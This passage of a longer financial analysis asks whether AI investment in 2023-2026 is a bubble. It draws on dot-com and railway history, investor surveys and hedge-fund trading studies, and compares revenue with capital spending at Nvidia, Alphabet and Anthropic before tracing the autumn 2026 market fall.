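| Apple | Not explosive | Explosive | Nothing sustained |
| Amazon | Not explosive | Not explosive | Nothing sustained |

(Sarkar and Wells also give slightly different dates for Nvidia, November 2023 to September 2024. They found strong signs of a bubble in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others.)

The two papers' results agree reasonably well about Tesla and Amazon but poorly about Microsoft. Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the tests. Sarkar and Wells's method allows only one episode per company, so it couldn't have found a second one in Nvidia after 2024. The data in both papers end before AI shares fell in autumn 2026.

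Even with hindsight, the dates of the dot-com boom are uncertain. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, more than four years before the main episode that Chen and colleagues found. The index stayed above its April 1995 level even at its lowest point in 2002, so anyone who sold in April 1995 would have done worse than someone who held on through the entire crash.

A lack of revenue doesn't explain these episodes well. Alphabet was already very profitable in October 2025, and Sarkar and Wells link the rise in its shares partly to better cloud results. Tesla's episode came as the company was proving it could make a profit. In both cases, good news about the business seems to have accompanied the explosive prices, much as RCA's shares rose fastest after advertising had begun to pay for radio.

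Adjusting for revenue and research spending removed the explosive signal from Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Their share prices had risen quickly, but no more than expected from how prices had moved with these two measures between 2006 and 2019. This is evidence against the idea that these companies' investors were paying only for a story. It is less reassuring about AI as a whole, because Nvidia's revenue depends on its customers' investment. Wang and Chen report that data centres brought in $75.2 billion of the company's $81.6 billion in revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Those customers may not earn enough to cover the cost until years after they have paid Nvidia.

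## Investor surveys and trading records: what buyers believed about future profits

A share price doesn't show why people paid it. One person who bought shares in an internet company in early 2000 may have expected it to earn a fortune. Another may have doubted its profits, thought the price ridiculous and planned to sell within a month, before it fell. According to the popular explanation, investors mistake an important technology for a profitable one, which would require many buyers of the first kind.

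There is some evidence for this mistake. *This Is How Tech Bubbles Form* (White, 2015) describes a study which found that people are overconfident about how well technology will succeed, and that this affects how they judge investments. But someone can be too confident that a machine will work without having an opinion on who will profit from it. Surveys and trading records from actual booms are more useful for learning what buyers believed about profits.

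### What investors told Robert Shiller

The Yale economist Robert Shiller has surveyed American investors since 1989. One of his questions, according to Business Insider's *ROBERT SHILLER*, is "Do you think the stock market is overvalued, undervalued, or about right?" He uses the answers to measure "valuation confidence", which is low when many people think shares cost too much.

Business Insider's *This is the chart that has Robert Shiller seriously worried* reports that dot-com investors' confidence in share valuations fell as prices rose. For years before the crash, people kept buying shares that they didn't think were good value, which suggests that they didn't think future profits justified the prices. Confidence among individual investors sank again around 2015, to its lowest level since the 2000 market peak.

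People can think shares are overpriced and still expect them to rise. The economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in a separate survey by UBS and Gallup that many investors near the peak thought the market was overvalued but wouldn't correct quickly.

To count investors who think shares are overpriced but still expect them to rise, a survey has to ask each person about both beliefs. Suppose 70 percent of investors call shares overpriced and 60 percent expect them to rise. At least 30 percent must believe both, but the true figure could be as high as 60 percent. Shiller (1999), in *Measuring Bubble Expectations and Investor Confidence*, built an index of "bubble expectations", the expectation that prices will rise only in the short run. It covers institutional investors twice a year from 1989 to 1998, so it stops before the steepest part of the boom. The index also changed a good deal from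 one half-year to the next, which suggests it did not measure settled beliefs about company profits.

Shiller found another belief that could keep people in an expensive market. The Irish Times' *Throwing the book at bubble buying* reports that in a survey for his book *Irrational Exuberance* (2000), 91 percent of wealthy individual investors agreed that the market would surely recover within a couple of years or so after another crash like that of October 1987. Anyone who believes this has little reason to worry about selling in time. The Nasdaq index took fifteen years to return to its March 2000 record.

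These questions were about the whole stock market, and an investor could think it overvalued while believing that a favourite internet company was cheap. According to Yale SOM's *United States Stock Market Confidence Indices*, the individuals surveyed came from a purchased list of "High-Grade Multi-Investors" until 1998, and from 1999 they were a random sample of high-income Americans. Some of the difference between earlier and later answers may therefore come from asking different people. Neither sample included many novices of modest means.

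### Hedge funds that bought anyway

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions. In theory, their managers should have noticed that internet shares were overpriced and sold them short, pushing the prices down. Stefan Nagel, a finance economist, said in Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* that this had been the main argument for why bubbles could not happen.

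Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked what shares 53 hedge fund managers owned between 1998 and 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the SEC. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. In March 2000, these shares made up 31 percent of the managers' combined share portfolio, compared with 21 percent of the whole market. The filings don't cover short positions, so they also looked at how the funds' returns moved with technology prices, and found that short selling had not cancelled out these holdings. Even funds that specialised in short selling didn't single out technology until the second half of 1999.

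As a group, the managers did not get out of technology before the crash. They were more successful at timing individual companies, since only about 280 out of 1,000 peaked in the first quarter of 2000. On average, the managers owned 0.54 percent of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40 percent at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5 percentage points a quarter, while one that copied their other holdings would have had almost no advantage.

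Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers knew technology shares were overvalued. They are probably right, but good timing is indirect evidence of what the managers believed. The study covers only twelve quarters, and the 4.5 points are barely distinguishable from luck. A manager can also time trades by following signals in share prices, without any opinion about future profits.

Stanley Druckenmiller, chief investment officer of Soros Fund Management, said in 1999 that the firm had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". In the third quarter of that year, the firm raised technology from less than 20 percent of its share portfolio to about 60 percent. Druckenmiller may have changed his mind about what the companies were worth, but he knew the case against them.

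Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to join in, and his firm sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999. One of its funds seems to have bet against the sector, and clients withdrew about a quarter of its assets in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares started to fall, Robertson announced that he was closing down. A manager's trades don't always reveal the manager's beliefs either, because someone who agreed with Robertson might have bought technology shares to keep clients.

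### Why it can pay to hold an overpriced share

Suppose a share is worth $50 and costs $100. Over the next quarter it will either rise to $120 or crash to $50. If the chance of a crash is 10 percent, the average outcome is

0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × $50 = $113

An investor who doesn't mind the risk should hold the share until the chance of a crash passes 29 percent. The calculation depends on when other people will sell, not on the company's profits.

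In Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's 2003 model of this idea, no fund is large enough to burst the bubble alone and no manager knows when the others will sell, so they all keep holding for a while. A piece of news can then start the crash by giving everyone the same moment to sell, even if it reveals little about profits. This complicates the trigger claim, because a bad quarter could set off a bust among investors who had expected bad results all along, since each would now expect the others to sell.

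The 53 managers owned only about 0.3 percent of all American shares, so they can't have inflated the market alone. Their strategy also required someone else to buy their shares at the end. NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* suggests the boom happened because optimistic individuals came to dominate the market and crowded out the pessimists. But in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. Hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers put in the most money.

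When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. These individuals best fit the popular explanation, though their buying would also make sense if they thought, like 91 percent of Shiller's respondents, that the market always comes back.

In *Bubble Investors*, Dhar and Goetzmann (2005) asked people who had bought shares in one telecoms company in 1999 or 2000 how they thought the market worked. A significant fraction held beliefs that conflict with efficient-market theory, the idea that prices already reflect what is known. Someone who hopes to outguess the market may be confident about a company's profits or about spotting the right day to sell, so these beliefs don't show which kind of buyer these people were. Buyers asked after a crash may also misremember why they bought.

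### Young fund managers and company insiders

Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel (2009) found in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* that, around the peak, younger mutual fund managers held more technology shares than older managers with a similar investment style. The younger managers also bought more technology shares after prices had risen and cut back after they had fallen, which the older managers did not do. The hedge funds, by contrast, reduced their holdings of a company around its peak. The younger managers seem to have taken recent prices as a guide to future ones, much like inexperienced traders in laboratory markets.

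Age is only a rough measure of experience. A 30-year-old manager might also hold more technology shares because they know the internet well, or because a bold bet can make a young manager's career. Clients put large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak, so savers who had never chosen a share themselves helped fund the trend-chasing.

Company insiders knew more than anyone about how uncertain the profits were, so Paul Schultz and Mir Zaman (2001), in *Do the Individuals Closest to Internet Firms Believe They Are Overvalued?*, examined whether insiders cashed in when their companies went public. Insiders mostly kept their shares, and the companies were actively buying other internet companies. Schultz and Zaman thought this fitted a race for market share better than a rush to sell overpriced shares.

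But insiders had other reasons to keep their shares. A founder who sells a large stake on the first day of trading alarms buyers, and lock-ups prevented sales for a while after that. Executives who think their company's shares are overpriced can also use them to pay for acquisitions. Insider sales rose as the lock-ups ended, although a founder whose whole fortune is in one company would be wise to sell some shares anyway.

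Even so, many insiders probably did believe in future profits, though they may also have recognized the uncertainty. A founder can know that most internet companies will fail and still think that growing fast is worth the gamble. Pástor and Veronesi's rational investors think similarly, without misjudging profits or planning to sell to a greater fool.

### AI investors in late 2026

Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers, conducted from October 2 to 8, 2026, had 161 respondents, who together managed $453 billion. About 45 percent expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42 percent did not, according to *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Yet the managers' net overweight in technology rose from 30 to 37 percent, the highest since August 2020.

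A net overweight of 37 percent means that the share of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark is 37 points larger than the share who hold less. For example, 50 percent might hold more and 13 percent less. The 42 percent who expected no bubble could include every manager who was overweight, so these figures don't show that managers were buying into something they expected to become a bubble, as Druckenmiller did. Better evidence that managers knew the risk comes from July, when a record 80 percent named owning semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade, meaning the one that too many investors had already made.

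By mid-October, some financiers had started to say that AI spending didn't look as if it could pay off, as Mills (2026) reports in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. Later that month, Rijo (2026), in *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*, reported that 60 percent of investors in a survey by the bank Barclays saw the financing of AI as a problem. That is different from doubting AI's eventual profits, since a company can run out of lenders before a sound investment pays off. Alex Altmann, a Barclays strategist, said on 28 October that an overwhelming majority of investors still wanted to bet on AI, and described them as being in a "denial phase" about strains in financing. (Barclays was one of the banks helping Anthropic to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had an interest in the outcome.)

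Investors' mood changed within weeks. Another Chinese report, 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), gives the sample and the fall in technology holdings for Bank of America's November survey. *Bank of America* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives the figures on fear of a bubble, and *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) gives the figures on cash.

| Bank of America survey | October 2026 | November 2026 |
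|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2–8 October | 6–12 November |
| Respondents | 161 | 169 |
| Assets they managed | $453 billion | $461 billion |
| Net overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | 23% | 34% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that 34 percent of respondents picked an AI bubble as their main tail risk. Others may also have thought AI was a bubble but worried more about something else. The figure can also rise because respondents have become less worried about another risk. In September and October, 31 to 33 percent picked an uncontrolled rise in bond yields, but only 13 percent did in November.

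Other answers in the November survey were more relevant to profits. Of the managers surveyed, 38 percent said companies were spending too much on AI, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان, in *«بنك أوف أمريكا»* (2026). Only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more, and 52 percent expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. But the managers weren't leaving the stock market, since their cash holdings fell and they remained overweight in technology.

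Falling prices may have caused some of these doubts. Greenwood and Shleifer (2013), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six sets of surveys taken between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns after prices had risen, when standard financial models implied low returns. People also put more money into mutual funds when they were optimistic, so the survey answers reflected real beliefs. If November's managers were like those investors, they may have worried about AI spending partly because AI shares had dropped, in which case their worry can't explain why the drop began.

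Large investors interviewed after the November fall had not given up on AI. One of them, the investment firm Hirtle & Co, told Institutional Investor that expectations had been too high (*The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, 2026). 金融界's *AI交易急转* (2026) reports that by 1 December the "neoclouds", smaller and often heavily indebted companies that rent out AI computing power, had lost 51 percent of their market value since the end of September, while forecasts of their revenue were still rising. Venu Krishna of Barclays concluded that day that investors were worried about the companies' borrowing and financing, not the demand for their services. Revenue forecasts are a poor guide to what the sellers believed, but if Krishna is right, the sellers' main worry was whether the neoclouds could keep borrowing until the profits came.

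## AI spending from 2023 to 2026: how revenue compares with the money invested

Revenue at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took these figures from the prospectus for the company's first public sale of shares. AI may still be a bad investment for other reasons, but companies have found ways to charge for it, through subscriptions and fees based on how much customers use a model.

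AI developers know who will pay and for what, but the third part of a business model, the margin, is much less certain. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue. Nobody knows whether chip makers, cloud companies or developers will keep most of the profit in the long run. AI now looks more like British railways in the 1840s than radio in 1922. Railway passengers were already paying, but investors couldn't tell what the next line would earn.

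### Where the money goes

Adding up the revenue of every AI company counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays a model developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $40 for chips. The three sellers record a total of $200 in revenue, but only $100 came from an end user of AI.

Chip makers have done best so far. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products and other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).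 Sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70 percent in a year, while sales to other customers nearly tripled. Many of these other customers buy chips with borrowed money.

Cloud companies rent computing to others and also use it themselves. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the cloud business is booming and the company as a whole is spending more cash than it takes in. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $30.7 billion, up 103 percent in a year. Its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. (Not all of this is AI, since Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and office software.)

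But Alphabet's capital spending in the same quarter was $51.4 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, which means operations brought in about $42 billion. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares. It expects its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

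Companies have so far deducted only a small part of this spending from their reported profits. If Alphabet spreads $51.4 billion evenly over six years, it deducts about $2.1 billion each quarter. If the equipment turns out to last only three years, reported cloud profits will have been too high.

The neoclouds don't have an advertising business to pay for their chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, reported revenue of nearly $1.4 billion and an operating profit of about $52 million for the third quarter of 2025, but it lost money because the interest on its debt was about $311 million.

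### Anthropic's $104 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $94 billion of that loss was a non-cash accounting charge.

The charge came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody. So about 90 percent of the reported loss arose because investors thought Anthropic was worth more. Its operating loss over the nine months was only about $1.3 billion, and the remaining $9 billion or so came from other non-operating items.

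Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year before. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. By contrast, the dot-coms that failed in 2001 had mostly spent what investors gave them.

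In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. In its amended prospectus, the company blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue growth also slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

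Anthropic's spending commitments are the larger risk. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing over the next two decades, and $70 billion is due within twelve months. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over a year, not enough to cover the commitments due. It has enough cash to survive one such year, but not many.

Investors were willing to take the risk. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News describes as a record (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), while American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

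### The businesses that pay for AI

All of this depends on what AI is worth to the companies that use it. More than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 paid more than $10 million. The company also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent, which means that its customers from a year ago now pay, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then.

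A customer may multiply its spending by nine for an experiment that it later abandons. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, so it would be hurt if a few of them cut back. Mills reports that some companies are already moving work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to save money. She also cites Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, who thinks businesses may need ten or twenty years to redesign themselves around AI. If he is right, companies that bought chips this year could wait a long time for the revenue.

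### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known early estimate of how far AI revenue fell short of the investment. In *AI's $200B Question* (2023), he estimated the revenue that one year's chips had to earn over their lifetime. He doubled Nvidia's yearly sales to cover the other costs of a data centre, such as energy, then doubled the result on the assumption that the companies using the chips needed a 50 percent margin. Cahn found that AI revenue fell about $125 billion short of that total. When he repeated the calculation in *AI's $600B Question* (2024), the gap was $500 billion.

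The last column applies the same method to Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales, multiplied by four:

| | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's yearly sales rate | $50 billion | $150 billion | $430 billion |
| Cost including the rest of the data centre | $100 billion | $300 billion | $860 billion |
| Revenue needed over the chips' life | $200 billion | $600 billion | $1,720 billion |

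In just over two years, the revenue needed roughly tripled, while the revenue of the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, grew more than twentyfold. Cahn put OpenAI's yearly revenue at $3.4 billion in mid-2024. By July 2026, the two companies together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Annualised revenue is the latest month or so scaled up to a full year, so the companies had not yet earned that much in any twelve months. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026.

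AI companies did find customers, so anyone who read Cahn's essays as a forecast that they would not was wrong. The gap between revenue and investment is still very large in dollars, because companies kept raising their spending as revenue came in. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and that forecasters expected about twice as much for 2026.

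Cahn also worried that owners of AI chips would have little power over prices, because many companies can rent out the same chips. He contrasted them with the owner of the only track between two cities, who can charge as much as passengers will pay, though Harrogate's three railways show that track is not always a safe monopoly. So far he has been wrong about pricing power too. Anthropic paid a premium for computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it was scarce. But a shortage raises prices only until enough new data centres open.

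### How long the chips last

The length of time that equipment stays useful makes an enormous difference to how much revenue it has to earn. Suppose companies buy $700 billion of AI equipment and want a return of 10 percent a year. Out of every $100 of revenue, $40 goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, which leaves a cash margin of 60 percent to pay for the equipment. If the equipment lasts n years and is worth nothing afterwards, the yearly revenue needed is

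revenue = 700 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^(−n)) / 0.60

in billions of dollars. With a life of five years this comes to about $308 billion. These are the results under other assumptions:

| Life of the equipment | Revenue starts on time | Revenue starts a year late | On time, but investors want 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $469 billion | $739 billion | $511 billion |
| Five years | $308 billion | $405 billion | $348 billion |
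| Fifty years | $118 billion | $130 billion | $175 billion |

If revenue from a five-year chip starts a year late, the owner has only four years to earn back the investment, and the revenue needed each year rises by almost a third. For an asset that lasts fifty years, the same delay adds only about 10 percent. The Northern Pacific's track would still be usable when settlers arrived, although the railroad's creditors would not wait that long. An idle chip loses value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

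Some buyers already face this delay. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses until it can get electricity, while a newer generation of chips arrives. The equipment ages during the wait even if customers are eager and the business model is clear.

By contrast, a higher required return affects the longer-lived asset more. It raises the revenue needed by 49 percent for the fifty-year asset, compared with 13 percent for the five-year equipment. So the builder of an AI data centre should worry more about delay than about interest rates, while the reverse is true for the builder of a railway. Shareholders in AI companies are in a different position because they are also paying for profits from equipment that nobody has bought yet.

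The $700 billion is close to what four large American technology companies planned to spend in 2026, which Sterling puts at $720 billion to $740 billion. Only part of that goes on chips. If $420 billion bought equipment that lasts five years and $280 billion bought buildings and power connections that last twenty, the yearly revenue needed would drop from $308 billion to about $240 billion.

The revenue needed also grows with each year's purchases. If companies spent $700 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, they would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year by the time the first equipment wore out. For comparison, Google Cloud's total revenue is running at about $123 billion a year.

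The research company Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same years, according to Mills. This comparison leaves out the revenue that equipment bought in 2029 will bring in after 2030, but it also counts revenue that isn't available to repay the cost of the equipment. Gartner's revenue forecast could also be too low, as most AI forecasts have been in the past two years.

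### Does revenue cover the cost?

Warren and Gildea, who write for the research newsletter Exponential View, are more optimistic. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service today. Revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

Together these figures show how much building is on the way. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143. After two years of growth at 64 percent, revenue would be

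143 × 1.64² ≈ 385

That much revenue would therefore be necessary only if the yearly cost of data centres nearly quadrupled in two years. If revenue instead grew by 40 percent a year, which would be fast for most industries, it would reach only 280 and cover about 73 percent of the cost.

Growth of 64 percent is plausible. Google Cloud grew by 103 percent over the past year, and Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in a single quarter. But growing that fast gets harder as the amounts get larger, and both companies needed new data centres to do it.

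Warren and Gildea add that companies can still cut orders for chips that have not been delivered. This would help the buyers but shift part of the loss to Nvidia, whose own commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter. Cancelling orders would therefore not be enough to protect the industry as a whole from losses due to overbuilding.

The 143 percent also depends on what counts as revenue, which Warren and Gildea don't define in their summary. Most data centres sell computing to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, not directly to law firms or hospitals. Those developers may pay with money from customers or investors. Sometimes the investor is also the supplier. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud that then buys $10 billion of its chips, the chip maker has real sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Nvidia has backed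 neoclouds that buy its chips, and Google has invested in Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud.

Revenue that comes from investors changes the result only if there is a lot of it. If 30 percent of the revenue Warren and Gildea count came from investors, the other 70 percent would still just cover the cost of today's data centres (0.7 × 143 = 100). Revenue from real customers would then have to grow by about 96 percent a year to cover the cost of those on order. A fair estimate would leave out purchases that suppliers or other investors paid for, much as a fair test of the dot-coms would leave out advertisements that other dot-coms bought.

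Anthropic's accounts suggest that circular funding is a smaller problem than critics often assume, at least for this company. In the first half of 2026 its operations brought in more cash than they used, so customers were paying for its computing. Some of those customers may be startups funded by venture capital, and we can't infer much about OpenAI or the neoclouds from Anthropic's results. But money that went from Google to Anthropic and back to Google can't explain a rise in Anthropic's revenue, which comes from other parties.

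### The case that this is a mania

In a 2025 Wired article by Brian Merchant, Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of 8 on his and Kirsch's scale of bubble risk. The high score makes sense because people disagree strongly about where the profits will end up, the story that AI will do most human work is very exciting, and ordinary people can easily buy shares in Nvidia.

Investors can buy more pure plays now than they could then, including Anthropic, which strengthens the case on that factor. But they can also examine tens of billions of dollars in developers' revenue, which reduces uncertainty and weakens the case. The score can't separate these two effects, and it doesn't measure how much of the spending customers will pay for.

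Peak investment in AI is 3.6 percent of American GDP, compared with 2.2 percent for railways and 1.1 percent for the internet and telecoms, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). British railway investment was higher, reaching 7.3 percent of GDP in 1847. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, the economist Servaas Storm calls the data-centre boom a bubble and thinks the bust will be expensive for society as well as for investors. Storm wrote this about three years after the release of ChatGPT, before most of the revenue described here had arrived.

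The technology writer Ed Zitron is harsher. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), he describes the whole business as hundreds of billions of dollars invested in the hope of eventually making "single-digit billions". This was hard to defend even when it appeared in October 2026. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion in operating profit in the next quarter it reported. Some of that came from ordinary cloud services, but profit had tripled in a year when demand for AI drove most of the growth.

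Zitron's better argument is that chip sellers' share prices can hold only if customers buy more chips every quarter, and that much of the growth comes from startups renting chips with venture capital. Nvidia's sales would fall if a customer were happy with its data centre but decided not to build a second one. The resulting bust would closely resemble the one in telecoms, where people kept making phone calls while carriers stopped buying equipment.

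He also notes that people now have more to lose. Shares made up 37.9 percent of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25.9 percent in late 2000. This would make a crash more damaging, though not more likely.

The best counterargument is that AI companies are spending because they can't meet existing demand. Alphabet's cloud margin widened to 36.2 percent as the business expanded, whereas British railways' revenue per mile fell as their network grew. This argument is strong for 2026 but weaker for 2028, because railway dividends were also still rising in 1846, before the new lines opened.

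Wachter and Wachter treat AI spending as information about future productivity. They warn that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment, and they calculate how large a productivity boom would match the investment projected through 2027. This is a sensible way to work out what the companies are betting on, but it can't show that they are right, since the same method would have implied an enormous boom if applied to the railway plans of 1845.

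### What happened in autumn 2026

Lenders grew nervous before most shareholders did. Mills reports that companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. In mid-October, CoreWeave's bonds fell so far that they yielded more than 15 percent a year, and its shares dropped 15.5 percent before recovering a little. JPMorgan's chief executive confirmed that the bank was tightening credit, and about $18 billion of loans for a data-centre campus for the software company Oracle ran into trouble.

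The worry then spread to much larger companies. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reports that by late October the cost of insuring the debts of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default had risen to levels more typical of risky borrowers. The largest technology companies could still borrow, and raised tens of billions of dollars that week. In China, the STAR 50 index of technology shares had fallen about 40 percent since midyear, according to Sterling.

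Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent on 28 October after it published the results described above. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Taiwan's main index had its largest ever fall in points, which *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026) links to uncertainty over American data-centre policy after the midterm elections. The leading index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

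By the standards of the studies in earlier sections, the industry as a whole has not yet crashed. Greenwood and colleagues counted only falls of at least 40 percent as crashes. The neoclouds have passed that threshold, having lost 51 percent by the start of December.

### Missing revenue, scarce money or higher discount rates

The trigger claim requires news that revenue had fallen short of investors' expectations, and there was some. Anthropic's slower growth became known in mid-October, during the same days that CoreWeave's securities fell. But Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent on the news, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and AI borrowing had already dried up in September.

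Alphabet did disappoint investors, but mostly in search, its oldest business, where revenue grew by 12 percent when analysts had expected 15. Some investors fear that people will use AI instead of search. Gerut quotes David Wagner, a portfolio manager, who thought the cloud business had done well and "everything else" was the problem. Luke Lango, an analyst, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for its data centres with shareholders' money, and described the problem as "how do we pay for it". Neither of them thought demand for AI was weak.

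A shortage of financing fits the order of events much better. Borrowing fell while interest rates on AI debt rose sharply, which points to a shortage of willing lenders. If companies had decided they needed less money, lenders would have been competing for fewer borrowers, and rates should have fallen. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, found growing fear and exasperation among lenders. By early November, Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, described doubts about whether there was enough capital for everyone's plans.

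*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of about 7 percent, because most of its signed customers have excellent credit ratings. Investors in its new bonds want 15 or 16 percent. The two kinds of debt aren't quite alike, since customers' contracts back the older loans, but CoreWeave would pay at least $80 million more interest a year on each extra billion dollars than it would at 7 percent. A data centre that would have been profitable at the older rate may no longer be worth building.

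A general rise in interest rates may have added to the pressure. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) describes a participant in Wall Street's debate who couldn't say whether rates had reached the breaking point or would have to rise by another quarter or half a percentage point. Changes of that size affect what distant profits are worth today, but they can't explain the gap of eight percentage points between the interest rates on CoreWeave's old loans and its new bonds. Most of that gap compensates lenders for the risk of default.

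In Pástor and Veronesi's theory, the discount rate rises because the whole economy is about to depend on a technology. This roughly fits Alphabet, where cloud revenue doubled but the shares fell. It fits the neoclouds less well, because investors who feared that AI would soon be everywhere would have sold shares of all kinds, with no special reason to avoid the companies with the most debt.

Revenue had something to do with the fall in tech shares. Lenders worry about default because customers may not pay enough, soon enough, to cover the interest. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed financing, the returns on AI spending and the midterm elections as investors' worries on 5 November. But the fear was about revenue in 2028, and no company had yet reported a shortfall. If the trigger claim counts any worry about future revenue, it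 fits almost every fall in share prices.

Demand could still weaken despite Nvidia's excellent results. Cisco's sales kept growing for months after its shares peaked in March 2000. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, 12 percent more than in the last one, but the next quarter is a week longer. Revenue per week would therefore grow only about 4 percent, after a rise of 20 percent in the last quarter. Companies often forecast cautiously, so this may mean little. If the shortage of lenders is starting to reduce orders, the drop should appear first in Nvidia's $47.5 billion of sales to buyers other than the largest cloud companies.
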